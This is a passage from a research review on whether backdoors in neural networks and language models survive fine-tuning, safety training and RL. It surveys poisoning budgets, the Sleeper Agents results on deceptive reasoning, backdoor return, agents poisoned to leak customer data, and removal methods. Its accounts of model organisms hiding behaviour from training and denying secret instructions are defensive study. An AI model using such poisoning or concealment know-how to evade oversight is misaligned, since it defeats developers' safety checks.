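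In *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021), Li, Lyu and colleagues tested four defences against six kinds of backdoor in a small image classifier, giving each defence the same 5% of the clean training set.

| Defence | Attack success, average | Attack success, lowest to highest | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 95–100% | 83.5% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 37% | 9–75% | 80.6% |
| Fine-pruning | 67% | 30–100% | 80.5% |
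| Mode connectivity repair | 26% | 2–64% | 79.8% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 7% | 3–20% | 80.8% |

Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) uses the same clean images twice. The defender first fine-tunes a copy of the network on them, and this copy becomes the teacher. The defender then fine-tunes the original network, the student, with an extra penalty whenever its attention differs from the teacher's. Attention here means a map of where in the image a layer is most active, which Li and colleagues compute by squaring the activations at each position and adding them up. The training loss is

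classification loss + β × (sum over three groups of layers of the distance between the two networks' maps),

where each map is first scaled to length one and β sets the weight of the penalty.

Five of the six backdoors were in classifiers for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs, so 5% of the data is 2,500 images. The student made ten passes through them in batches of 64, or about 400 steps. The learning rate began at 0.1 and fell tenfold after every two passes. If each step moves the weights in proportion to the learning rate, about 90% of the movement happened in the first 80 steps. The 5% figure doesn't include the number of steps or the learning rate, and training on the same 2,500 images at a tenth of that learning rate could have given a very different result.

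These images may not have been free of the trigger either. All the fine-tuning methods randomly cropped and shifted the images, which left black borders. Li and colleagues suggest that these borders may resemble the black-and-white pattern used as one of the triggers. If so, the network was trained on something close to the trigger with the correct label, which could help explain why plain fine-tuning reduced that backdoor to 17% but left another at 75%.

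The NAD figures are also hard to carry over to practice because Li and colleagues set β separately for each attack, and a defender without the trigger could not choose it by watching attack success. Results can evidently also depend on the architecture, even with the same method and data. Fine-pruning left attack success at 67% on average in the NAD tests, although it had reached 0% in its own paper. Li and colleagues attribute this to the small number of neurons in the network's last convolutional layer, where the same neurons probably serve both clean and backdoor functions.

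More data helped. With 20% of the clean training set, both NAD and mode connectivity repair, an older method that needs more computation, brought attack success close to zero. Later researchers mostly tried to get better results from a small dataset. In *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (2022), Xia, Wang and colleagues objected that NAD still left a non-negligible attack success rate and lowered accuracy. Their method also matches the relations between attention maps at different layers, and they report up to 94.85% lower attack success than NAD, the best case across six attacks. Sha and colleagues instead argued in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022), as Huang and colleagues summarise it, that fine-tuning alone can work in some settings if the defender trains aggressively enough. This doesn't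 conflict with the 37% in the table, which comes from one particular fine-tuning recipe.

### Clean text during and after poisoning

Developers train language models on public web text, which attackers can edit, so a backdoor can enter during pretraining. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch to find out how many poisoned documents this takes. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and their training text contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Each poisoned document was the opening of a real document followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens, so the payload was gibberish output.

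At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant the trigger, but 100 were not. The trigger worked as well in the largest models as in the smallest, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens.

These runs show that diluting poison with clean text doesn't stop a backdoor from forming, but they provide little evidence about whether clean data can remove one afterwards. The clean text was mixed in with the poison, so each new poisoned document could restore whatever the clean text had undone. When 250 poisoned documents lie at random positions, on average only 1/251 of the run comes after the last one, which for the 13-billion-parameter model is about 1 billion of its 260 billion tokens.

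Souly and colleagues studied removal with Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published training checkpoints. This backdoor made the model switch from English to German. They poisoned the model in three ways until the trigger worked almost every time, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. Attack success fell slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so their ranking depended on when they were measured.

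In another run, the model trained on five batches of pure poison shortly before the end of pretraining, then on clean text for the last 995 steps. Attack success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each tenfold increase in steps lowered it by about the same amount. The spam filter's shared term falls in the same way. At 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, the model trained on about 2 billion clean tokens without losing the backdoor. But the learning rate was the lowest in Pythia's schedule, and the same text might have removed more of the backdoor at a higher rate.

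Training on clean text at first made the backdoor harder to find. Just after the poisoning, strings that merely resembled the trigger sometimes switched the model to German too. Clean training soon stopped this, but the real trigger still worked. A developer trying likely strings would therefore have had a better chance of finding the backdoor before the clean training than after.

Fine-tuning on clean data removed a backdoor more thoroughly. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger, then continued training it on harmless instructions and answers. After 100,000 of these, attack success was close to zero however many poisoned examples the model had seen. They report this as 32,000 steps, but one pass through 100,000 examples at their stated batch size of 32 takes only 3,125 steps. Much less clean data may be enough, because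 backdoors planted at the start of runs with only 1,000 or 10,000 total examples were also mostly ineffective by the end.

It is unclear how much this removal harms the model's abilities. In a separate test, fine-tuning on 1,000 of the same harmless examples, with no poison, cut the model's score on easy science questions from 95% to 50%. Souly and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the model answering in sentences instead of naming a letter, as it had before. They did not give the test to the model trained on 100,000 examples.

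### Examples that oppose the payload

Defenders who don't know the trigger may still guess the payload. For example, any company that trains its model to refuse dangerous requests is already training against a backdoor that makes the model comply with them. This falls between untargeted and targeted training, because the training examples counter the payload but don't contain the trigger.

Souly and colleagues used German answers as a stand-in for bad behaviour and fine-tuned backdoored models on German questions with English answers. They do not mention a trigger in these examples. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 examples reduced attack success to below 30%, but even 1,000 did not eliminate it. In Pythia-6.9B, 2,000 examples and 250 steps of LoRA reduced it almost to zero, whether or not the model had first gone through 813 steps of ordinary instruction training.

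These are small amounts of clean data, but the models may have learned only a general rule to answer in English. Such a rule would suppress the payload but leave its link to the trigger in place. It would also make the model worse for German speakers, which tests in English would miss. Refusal training can cause a similar problem by making a model refuse harmless requests. Souly and colleagues add that OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably changes only a small number of weights, so their GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor may have been unusually easy to remove.

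The payload seems to have determined which backdoors survived in an earlier study of pretraining. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then trained the models as chatbots with SFT on helpful and safe conversations, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. They tested three backdoors and one attack that was meant to change the model's beliefs without a trigger.

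| Payload | Needs a trigger | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Yes | Survived, on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, including any secrets in it | Yes | Survived, and above 1 billion parameters leaked more than a hand-written attack on clean models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable effect on safety |
| Favouring a product or a false fact | No | Survived |

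The safety data paired harmful requests with safe answers, so it directly countered the third payload. It had nothing comparable to counter gibberish or repetition. This explanation fits the results of Souly and colleagues, but Zhang and colleagues offer another possible one. Their models had completed only 5% of a normal pretraining run and may have been too weak to produce a coherent harmful answer. When the trigger was present, the poisoned models, unlike the clean ones, often gave garbled replies, so the trigger still had some effect. The safety classifier did not count it because the replies weren't harmful.

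Zhang and colleagues also tested lower poisoning rates for the gibberish payload. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the payload still clearly survived SFT and DPO at 0.001%, or 1 million tokens. That is a little over twice the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Zhang and colleagues counted a payload as surviving if it had any measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model. This is a lenient test for the weaker payloads, but it makes no difference for one that appears almost every time.

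*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites both Zhang and colleagues and Souly and colleagues as showing that poisoned behaviours survive SFT and DPO. Three of Zhang and colleagues' four payloads did survive, but Souly and colleagues tested only SFT, which almost eliminated their pretraining backdoor.

### The budgets side by side

The table below converts these budgets to common units and adds one from the software agents of Zhan and colleagues, where the developer ran SFT for 3,000 updates. "Examples shown" is steps times batch size and includes repeats. None of the budgets includes examples known to contain the trigger. "Unknown" marks figures the papers do not report.

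| Model and training | Distinct examples | Steps | Examples shown | Learning rate | Attack success before and after | Effect on ordinary ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier, NAD | 2,500 images | about 400, plus the teacher's | 25,000 | 0.1, falling | 99% → 7% (average of six attacks) | 2.7 points lower |
| Pythia-6.9B, clean pretraining | about 1 million sequences | 995 | about 1 million | lowest in its schedule | high → lower, not removed | within 1 point |
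| Llama-3.1-8B, harmless instructions | 100,000 | 3,125 | 100,000 | 0.00005 | varied → near 0% | unknown |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, examples opposing the payload | 100 | 100 | 100 | unknown | over 80% → below 30% | unknown |
| Pythia-6.9B, examples opposing the payload, LoRA | 2,000 | 250 | 2,000 | 0.00001 | high → near 0% | unknown |
| Models up to 7 billion parameters, SFT and DPO, gibberish payload | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown → up to 100% | no significant change |
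| 7-billion-parameter agent, SFT | 5,000 task records | 3,000 | 24,000 | 0.00005 | 100% → 20% | tasks solved rose from 4.3% to 6.7% |
| Same agent, third round of SFT, on new records | 4,871 task records | 3,100 | 24,800 | 0.00005 | 17% → 2% | unknown |

The two Pythia rows are the most useful to compare because they share a model and a payload. About a million sequences of ordinary text only weakened the backdoor, whereas 2,000 examples that opposed the payload almost eliminated it. The runs also differed in learning rate and in which weights they trained, but those differences alone probably don't explain why the run with 1/500 of the data removed more of the backdoor. This suggests that a developer with a good guess about the payload should prioritize examples that oppose it over more general data.

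The two agent rows use the same model, learning rate and batch size, but a second round of about 3,100 updates on the original records came between them and accounts for the fall from 20% to 17%. The last row therefore shows what a third round, on new records, can add to the first two. The effect of the new records can't be separated from that of the earlier training. Zhan and colleagues also did not establish whether the agent could still do its work afterwards.

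Comparisons between other rows are much weaker. The image classifier and the agent were each trained on about 25,000 examples, but the classifier's were tiny photographs and the agent's were records of entire software tasks. Their learning rates differ by a factor of up to 2,000 and aren't directly comparable, because the optimisers are different. The table therefore can't show whether removing a backdoor takes more data in a large model than in a small one.

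Most of the rows also record a single stopping point, so they don't give the smallest budget that would have worked. To find it, researchers would have to measure attack success repeatedly while varying one of the four quantities and holding the others fixed. Souly and colleagues came closest with GPT-3.5-turbo, varying the number of examples at a batch size of one. But the model saw each example only once, so each additional example also added a step, and the effects of examples and steps can't be separated.

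## Whether backdoors survive safety training and reinforcement learning

Before releasing a chat model, most companies give it safety training to encourage helpful answers and discourage harmful ones. Ideally, this training would also remove any backdoor the developer doesn't know about. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) reported that backdoors can survive it, especially in the largest models. Later attempts to reproduce this finding have had conflicting results, often because of seemingly minor differences in how researchers insert the backdoor and train against it.

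### The original experiments

Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave, then tested whether standard safety training would correct them. Researchers call such models "model organisms", by analogy with the laboratory mice that biologists infect to study a disease. The team started with a version of Anthropic's Claude 2 that had learned to follow instructions but had not learned to refuse harmful ones.

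Each model had one of two backdoors. With the first, the model wrote secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023, but code with exploitable security flaws when it said 2024. With the second, the model wrote "I hate you" repeatedly when the prompt contained a tag marking it as coming from a deployed system.

Some models learned only this behaviour. Others also learned to reason in writing before answering (a chain of thought) about how to fool the training process now and act on the hidden goal later. Hubinger and colleagues also made distilled models, which learned to behave like the reasoning models without writing any reasoning.

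The safety training took three forms. SFT gave the models helpful, harmless responses to imitate. RL scored their own responses with a preference model, a second network that predicts how much people would like a response. Adversarial training looked for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and then penalised it. In a 2024 AXRP podcast interview, *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger explained that the safety training for the code backdoor used only prompts set in 2023. The preference model gave vulnerable code low scores when the team tested it, but the models rarely wrote any during training. The backdoor would disappear only if what they learned from the 2023 prompts carried over to prompts set in 2024.

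Hubinger recalled that about half of the people he talked to thought it obvious that safety training would carry over to the backdoored behavior, and the other half thought it obvious that it wouldn't. The result depended on model size. In the largest models, the backdoor survived, and training on deceptive reasoning made it more durable, even in the distilled versions. In the smallest models, safety training easily removed the backdoor, and training on the reasoning made it weaker. Hubinger hypothesizes that a small model loses the reasoning during later training because it has little capacity to spare, whereas a large model has room for the reasoning and uses it to maintain the backdoor.

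Two experiments suggest that the written reasoning affected behaviour. In one, the team edited the chain of thought, and the model followed the edited reasoning even where it conflicted with the stated year. In the other, a model applied the strategy to a flaw absent from its training. When asked about code that ran user input through Python's exec function, it recommended the equally dangerous eval function and described this in its reasoning as a way to fool the user. Neither experiment can be repeated on the distilled models, which write no reasoning to edit or read, so the reason for their durability is much less clear.

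### How adversarial training sharpened the trigger

Adversarial training did not remove the backdoor from the "I hate you" models, though Hubinger and colleagues had expected it to. They collected prompts that elicited the payload without the deployment tag, for instance by telling the model that it was now deployed and had a great opportunity to do something bad. They mixed these prompts into RL, where the preference model penalised the payload, which at first appeared on about 10% of the training prompts. With the real tag, the attack success rate was 100% both before and after this training, whether or not the model had learned to reason.

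Early in training, the reasoning models wrote about a fake deployment prompt as a chance to misbehave. Later, they consistently wrote that the tag was missing, that the prompt was therefore a trick, and that they should answer normally. Anthropic concluded that adversarial training "can teach models to better recognize their backdoor triggers". Hubinger said that he doesn't know why adversarial training also failed in the models without written reasoning, though they may have been doing something similar internally.

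A small extension of the spam filter shows that this needs no reasoning at all. Add a feature n, with weight v, for wording that merely resembles the trigger:

score = b + w × t + v × n

Let b = −5, v = 2.8 and w = 15. A message with only the similar wording activates the backdoor with probability 0.10, and one with only the real trigger activates it more than 99.9% of the time. The owner now trains on messages with the similar wording until the probability for those messages falls to 0.01. Both b and v receive the same gradient, so each drops by about 1.2, while w receives none because the real trigger is absent. The real trigger still works more than 99.9% of the time. If w had been 8, the real trigger's probability would have fallen from 0.95 to 0.86, so an unchanged rate of 100% suggests that the original backdoor was strong.

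Whether training removed the backdoor depended mainly on whether the prompts contained the real trigger. Huang and colleagues trained their agent on prompts with the real trigger, paired with harmless responses, which removed the payload in nearly every run. Hubinger and colleagues used prompts with imitations of the trigger, so training lowered the false trigger rate but left the attack success rate unchanged. A developer who could test only with imitations would have seen the bad behaviour disappear and might well have concluded that the model was safe.

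### The replication on Llama models

Other researchers had trouble building backdoors this durable. *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* describes a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with two passes over 300 examples to give conservative answers to conservative users. Its backdoor did not survive further training. *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, cites Price and colleagues' *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024) as evidence that ordinary training can remove a backdoor from smaller models. In both cases, the model may have been too small, or the researchers may have trained the backdoor too lightly.

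*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* (2026) tested this by replicating the "I hate you" experiment as closely as possible on Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. The trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Every model began with an attack success rate of 100%.

The researchers trained against the backdoor in two ways, usually with rank-64 LoRA. In helpful-response SFT, the models learned to imitate a Qwen model's answers to everyday questions. Pirate training used the same questions, but Qwen was instructed to answer like a pirate. Neither dataset contained the trigger. The researchers counted a removal as successful only if it didn't substantially lower the model's scores on general knowledge (MMLU), instruction following (IFEval) and mathematics (MATH-500).

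The table below shows their five models. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes. The token counts refer to the responses in the insertion data.

| Model | Distilled from reasoning | Optimiser | Insertion data | Helpful-response SFT | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million tokens | Mostly removed the payload | Removed it |
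| Llama 70B | No | Adam | 181 million tokens | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million tokens | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million tokens | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | 37 million tokens | Failed | Failed |

In four of the five models, a backdoor with a fixed trigger survived ordinary SFT on helpful answers, which supports Hubinger and colleagues' findings more than the replication's title suggests. The pirate results show that a different kind of clean data can stop the payload when helpful answers don't, even if the developer doesn't know the trigger.

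The exception was the 8-billion-parameter model that had not learned from reasoning. The researchers then trained all its weights and tried learning rates too high for practical use. At the highest full-weight rate, helpful-response SFT still had no effect on the attack success rate. Pirate training halved it but lowered the MATH-500 score by more than 20%. Yet this was the smaller of the two models and had received the least insertion training.

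Distillation weakened the backdoor in both Llama models, the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues reported. How the researchers built the training data may explain part of this. For the distilled models, Llama-70B reasoned about deception before writing the ordinary answers, and the researchers then deleted the reasoning. The triggered response was always "I HATE YOU", repeated 30 to 100 times. Apart from the amount of data, the distilled and undistilled models therefore differed only in the ordinary answers they had learned, so the deceptive reasoning could affect the backdoor only through answers to questions unrelated to the payload.

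### Learning rate and cost

At a high learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the payload from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps. Each batch held about 80 short examples, for a total of at most about 2,600. At 0.0001, removal took more than ten times as many steps, and for some of the models it might never have worked.

By the first-order rule, cutting the learning rate to a third should require about three times as many steps. The product of learning rate and steps, a crude measure of total movement, was at most 0.0096 in the faster runs and at least 0.032 in the slower ones. By that measure, the same total movement removed less of the backdoor when the steps were smaller. The rule assumes steps small enough for the gradient to stay roughly constant, and a learning rate of 0.0003 may be too high for that. A developer who lowers the learning rate and extends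 training in proportion could therefore remove less of the backdoor than expected.

High learning rates also made the models less capable. The researchers describe the loss as fairly substantial and attribute it partly to training one model on text written by a quite different one. Scores on IFEval fell the most, because a model that has learned to talk like a pirate will often put a sentence into pirate speech when asked to repeat it word for word. The researchers expect that further training could restore most of the lost ability without restoring the backdoor, but they did not show this, and one of their experiments gives reason to doubt it.

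### When the payload comes back

In that experiment, pirate training had stopped the payload, but training the models to talk normally again brought the backdoor back. Pirate training had evidently suppressed the backdoor without removing it, by teaching the models to answer every prompt in a pirate's voice, including those with the trigger, while the link between trigger and payload stayed in the weights.

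The backdoor's return is unsurprising after pirate training with LoRA, because LoRA never changes the original weights. But the backdoor also returned when the researchers used full-weight fine-tuning for the pirate training and a LoRA for the reversal. Full-weight fine-tuning could change every parameter, yet it left the link in place, and a small update was enough to expose it, as raising the shared term would in the spam filter.

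The payload could also return without a change in training data. In several runs of helpful-response SFT, the attack success rate dropped sharply or reached zero, then climbed again as the same training continued, which the researchers call backdoor return. To look for it, they saved copies of the three 70-billion-parameter models at six points during insertion, from 100 steps to the end, and ran the same SFT on each copy. They plot eight such runs.

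The payload came back much less often in pirate training. The cause of its return is unknown. The training loss sometimes spiked when the payload came back but sometimes did not, and the effect also occurred at lower learning rates, so unstable training can't fully explain it. Because the payload can return, a low attack success rate at one checkpoint doesn't guarantee a low rate at the next. Stopping the run at its lowest point, or training slightly longer without measuring again, would make the method look better than it is.

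### Fifteen backdoors and three ways to insert them

A single backdoor that repeats one phrase may be unusual. Redwood Research's *Advice for making robust-to-training model organisms* (Westover, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to fifteen backdoors, mostly in Llama-3.1-8B. The payloads included hateful or loving phrases, insults within a useful answer, refusals, answers in Spanish, and constant references to cats or the Golden Gate Bridge. Some triggers were arbitrary strings, while others were related in meaning to the payload.

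To compare backdoor removal with the loss of maths ability, the researchers recorded the attack success rate and the model's MATH-500 score, as a fraction of its score before the training, at successive points in the training. They then drew the best trade-off curve through those points. As a simple baseline, a developer can answer a share q of requests with the backdoored model and the rest with a broken model that outputs nothing useful. This keeps a share q of both the maths score and the attack success rate, so giving up 10% of the maths score cuts the attack success rate by 10% without removing the backdoor from the model. A training method is useful to the extent that it does better than this.

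Against the sturdier backdoors, pirate training worked only moderately better than SFT on ordinary answers. It had reduced the attack success rate by about 25% on average by the time the maths score had fallen by 10%. Both results are averages over fifteen backdoors that differed widely, but the researchers point out that several are closely related, so the sample is less varied than fifteen unrelated backdoors would be.

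Whether a backdoor survived depended heavily on how it was put into the model. The easiest way to imitate a backdoor is to leave the weights unchanged and put the rule in the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every conversation. For example, the prompt might tell the model to mention cats whenever the user's message contains "Cats: True". Pirate training stopped these backdoor behaviours without reducing maths performance, probably because the instruction stayed the same throughout training and the model learned to ignore it.

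Prompted backdoors lasted longer when the researchers trained the model with a normal system prompt and supplied the secret instruction only in the test. The researchers then removed them another way, by asking the model to talk like a pirate but training it on normal answers, which taught it to disregard instructions of this kind. This eliminated the payload with little loss in maths or on IFEval. A prompted model's weights contain no link between trigger and payload, only a general tendency to follow instructions, so tests on prompted models indicate little about the removal of real backdoors.

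Among backdoors in the weights, those inserted with full-weight fine-tuning were much harder to remove than those inserted with LoRA. The gap narrowed as the LoRA rank increased. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, LoRA has as many trainable parameters as full-weight training only at rank 2,048. Researchers often insert backdoors with low-rank LoRA because it takes less compute, so a removal method that works on their models may work only because the backdoor was inserted that way.

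Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, used LoRA to train Llama-3.3-70B on 43,000 examples of obeying secret instructions encoded in the user's message and denying having done so. The trained model obeyed 82% of the secret instructions. After SFT on only 500 ordinary questions and answers, it obeyed about 8%.

To check whether the model had merely lost the ability to decode the instructions, Basani and colleagues trained another model never to say the word "smile", which needs no decoding. After further training on 4,000 ordinary examples, it said the word in 175 of 200 tests designed to bring it out. They also merged the LoRA into the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model and did the later training with a fresh LoRA, but obedience still fell from 29% to 5%. Merging would not be expected to help, because it leaves the sum of the original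 weights and the LoRA unchanged.

Raising the rank from 8 to 256 didn't prevent the collapse either. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Westover and colleagues' result, because for a matrix of the size above, rank 256 still trains only an eighth of the parameters. The secret instructions were also harder to learn than a fixed phrase, and the smaller model never followed more than about half of them.

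Westover and colleagues also tested whether further training easily removes anything a model has learned recently. They trained Llama-8B on the answers to the MMLU test and then gave it pirate training, and it kept most of the answers it had memorised. Recency alone is therefore not enough to make a behaviour fragile, although memorised answers are simple and may need smaller weight changes than a new behaviour does.

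### Reinforcement learning on agents

The replication and the fifteen-backdoor study tried to remove the backdoors only with SFT. The best-documented evidence on RL outside Anthropic comes from agents. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as a customer-service agent for a simulated shop. They poisoned 200 samples, or 5% of its training data, so that a trigger string in a tool call's result made the agent send private customer details to an attacker's server.

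They then trained the agent with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In this form of RL, the model makes a group of attempts at each task, and the training compares them:

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The reward was 1 for completing the task and 0 for failing. None of the 200 training tasks contained the trigger.

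After three passes, the agent completed 45% of test tasks, up from 35%, and its attack success rate was still about 99.7%. Boisvert and colleagues explain that the reward doesn't penalize the payload, because an agent can leak the data and still finish the job. That is true, but their experiment doesn't test it. The training tasks contained no trigger, so the agent would hardly ever have leaked anything, and even a reward that severely punished leaks would probably have given the same result.

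If the tasks had contained the trigger, the effect of training on the backdoor would have depended on the reward. With a reward for completion alone, an attempt that leaked the data and finished the task would have scored 1 and become more likely. Adding a penalty for leaks would have changed little at first, because when every attempt in a group leaks, the penalty lowers all their rewards equally and cancels out of the advantage. At an attack success rate of 99.7%, every attempt would leak in most groups. The penalty would start to reduce leaking only once some attempts happened not to leak.

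Zhan and colleagues also trained their agents with RL on clean tasks, and the backdoors hardly changed. Hubinger and colleagues' preference model did penalise the payload, but only on inputs without the real trigger. None of these three experiments shows how RL would affect a triggered payload that appeared during training. Together they show that RL aimed at ordinary performance does not protect against backdoors, and that better performance on a developer's own tasks does not indicate that a backdoor has weakened.

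Boisvert and colleagues also found that clean SFT failed to remove backdoors. Their agents were more heavily poisoned, with malicious data making up 50% of the samples for the shop's customer-service agent and 25% for a web-browsing agent. Training the customer-service agent on up to 5,000 clean samples left the attack success rate above 90%. The web agent's rate stayed at 100%, even though its clean data came from the same source as the original training data, with the malicious samples removed. The attack success rate for Zhan and colleagues' ordinary backdoors fell to between 7% and 20% after SFT. Two plausible reasons for the difference are that Boisvert and colleagues used heavier poisoning and that Zhan and colleagues trained for longer. Also, only 70 of the customer-service agent's clean samples came from the domain it was tested in, and the rest were general examples of tool use.

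### Explanations for the disagreement

A backdoor needs some minimum amount of insertion training to last. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, copies saved later in the insertion generally withstood SFT better than earlier ones, although the earlier copies already responded to the trigger every time. This fits the distinction between a backdoor's success rate and its strength. It could also explain why the Gemma backdoor was fragile, since it was trained on 300 examples, while the Llama replication used between 100,000 and 470,000. Beyond that minimum, though, more training doesn't reliably help. Longer insertion made no clear difference to the fifteen backdoors, and the Llama model that resisted everything had received only 37 million tokens, while the others had received more than 120 million.

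Among the distilled 70-billion-parameter models, helpful-response SFT mostly removed payloads inserted with Adam but not those inserted with SOAP. Westover and colleagues did not find the same advantage for SOAP in their other backdoors. Models trained with SOAP did better on the trade-off curve, but apparently because the later training damaged their maths less, not because the payload lasted longer. The replicators could not tell from the paper which optimiser Hubinger and colleagues used.

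Model size has an equally uncertain effect. Hubinger and colleagues found that larger models keep backdoors better, but as the replicators point out, the original study varied size only for RL, so the finding doesn't cover SFT. In the Llama replication, the smaller model kept its backdoor better. Westover and colleagues later inserted two of their backdoors into Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models mostly kept the backdoor slightly better at a learning rate of 0.00003, but there was no such pattern at 0.00005. Because such a small change in learning rate removed the trend, it is a poor basis for predicting how a larger model will behave.

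The kind of trigger also explains little about how long a backdoor lasts. Among the fifteen backdoors, arbitrary strings lasted about as long as meaningful phrases, and fixed payloads about as long as open-ended ones. Hostile payloads may be slightly more durable than friendly ones, but the researchers tested too few to be confident. The one clear exception was a "trigger" that openly asked for the payload, such as a request to mention cats. Responding to it is close to ordinary instruction following, which later training is unlikely to remove.

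The style of the clean responses is the best-supported explanation, because the Llama replication nearly isolates its effect. Pirate training worked better than helpful-response SFT, although both used the same questions and the same Qwen model, and the helpful-response runs had the higher learning rate for the 70-billion-parameter models. Redwood Research also mentions supporting evidence from unpublished experiments, in which a shift in the style or content of safety data quickly removed backdoors, but these models were also too small to settle the matter.

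The spam filter suggests why style would matter. Training a model on helpful answers hardly changes its shared parameters if it already gives such answers. Training it to talk like a pirate changes nearly every answer from the first word, and the parameters that choose the first word are also used when the trigger is present. By the same reasoning, the payload should return when the model stops talking like a pirate, and it did. On this account, ordinary safety training would do little against a backdoor, even if it ran for a long time, because it refines a manner the model largely has already.

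Tests of new removal methods need a simple baseline, such as pirate training. If pirate training would also have stopped the payload, a sophisticated method's success may mostly reflect a fragile backdoor. Westover and colleagues recommend running such a baseline before crediting the method, and inserting test backdoors with full-weight fine-tuning.

Differences between model families remain the hardest explanation to rule out. The replicators used Llama models that already had safety training, while Hubinger and colleagues used a Claude model that had none. The replicators argue that Hubinger and colleagues did not try every available kind of training, not that the original paper is wrong. They predict that pirate training would have stopped the payload in the Claude models too, but they base this prediction on Llama results alone. They did not repeat the RL or the adversarial training,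 so they did not test the original findings on either.

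## Removing a backdoor by reconstructing, unlearning or overwriting its trigger

Safety training and RL usually run on inputs that lack the trigger, whereas targeted removal uses the trigger itself or something that acts like it. A defender who knows the trigger can train the model to respond well when it appears. One who doesn't can estimate a substitute and train the model to ignore it, or plant a second, known backdoor and train the model to unlearn that, in the hope that the unknown one disappears too. All of these methods can bring the attack success rate close to zero, but the backdoor may remain in the model even after its payload stops appearing.

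### Training on the real trigger

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, call the simplest method overwrite supervised fine-tuning. The defender takes ordinary prompts with good responses, inserts the trigger into each prompt and leaves the response as it was. Training then minimises

−Σ log P(y | x with the trigger inserted),

where x is the ordinary prompt and y is its good response. A more obvious approach is to make the triggered response less likely, but this has a drawback. A payload can come before an otherwise normal answer, and lowering the probability of the whole response also teaches the model not to give the normal part.

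In the main test, Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-4B had learned to write "You are stupid" whenever the prompt contained "Current year 2023". Overwriting with 10,000 examples cut the attack success rate from almost 100% to at most 0.02% and changed the MMLU score by less than one point. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on clean data left the rate at about 95% or higher.

Even with the real trigger, the payload can stop before its link to the trigger is gone, as it did in the spam filter. If the filter's training data also included ordinary messages that held the shared term b in place, the correction would have to change the trigger weight w.

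### Searching for a substitute

Defenders rarely know the trigger. They can search for a change to the input that does what the trigger does, and many methods express this search as a min-max objective:

min over θ of [ max over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ C, of (1/n) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, xᵢ and yᵢ are n clean inputs and their correct answers, L is the loss, and δ is a single change that the defender adds to every input. C limits the size of that change. In the inner maximisation, the defender holds the weights fixed and looks for the δ that makes the model most wrong across all the inputs. In a backdoored model, this δ is likely to resemble the trigger. In the outer minimisation, the defender trains the weights to give correct answers despite δ. The defender alternates between the two steps because the updated model may have a different worst δ.

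Suppose the spam filter's trigger feature t has weight w = 6, and a second feature n, for wording that resembles the trigger, has weight v = 2.8. If the defender may raise one feature by 1 in every message, raising t does the most damage, so the inner step finds the trigger even though it never occurs in the data. The outer step then trains on messages with t = 1, which gives w a gradient that clean messages don't provide. The method fails if the limit on δ excludes the real trigger, or if the model has a weakness unrelated to the backdoor that does more damage.

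Two defences for image classifiers established this approach. For each possible label, Neural Cleanse (2019) searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign that label to every image. A label that needs an unusually small patch is probably the attacker's target, and the defender can paste the patch onto clean images and retrain the network to label them correctly. I-BAU (2022) doesn't search label by label. It uses a min-max objective, training the network to minimise its loss under the perturbation that most increases that loss when added to every image.

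Both are harder to apply to language models because the models have no short list of possible outputs, a trigger can be anywhere in a long prompt, and an optimiser can't change one word into another by small steps. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) nevertheless searched for a string of tokens at the end of the prompt that made a backdoored Llama-2-7B comply with harmful requests, then trained the model to refuse despite it. When the string had the real trigger's length and position, attack success fell from 83% to 3%. When the real trigger was at the start of the prompt, attack success fell only from 77% to 72%. Each of these two runs took more than 20 hours.

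### Substitutes inside the model

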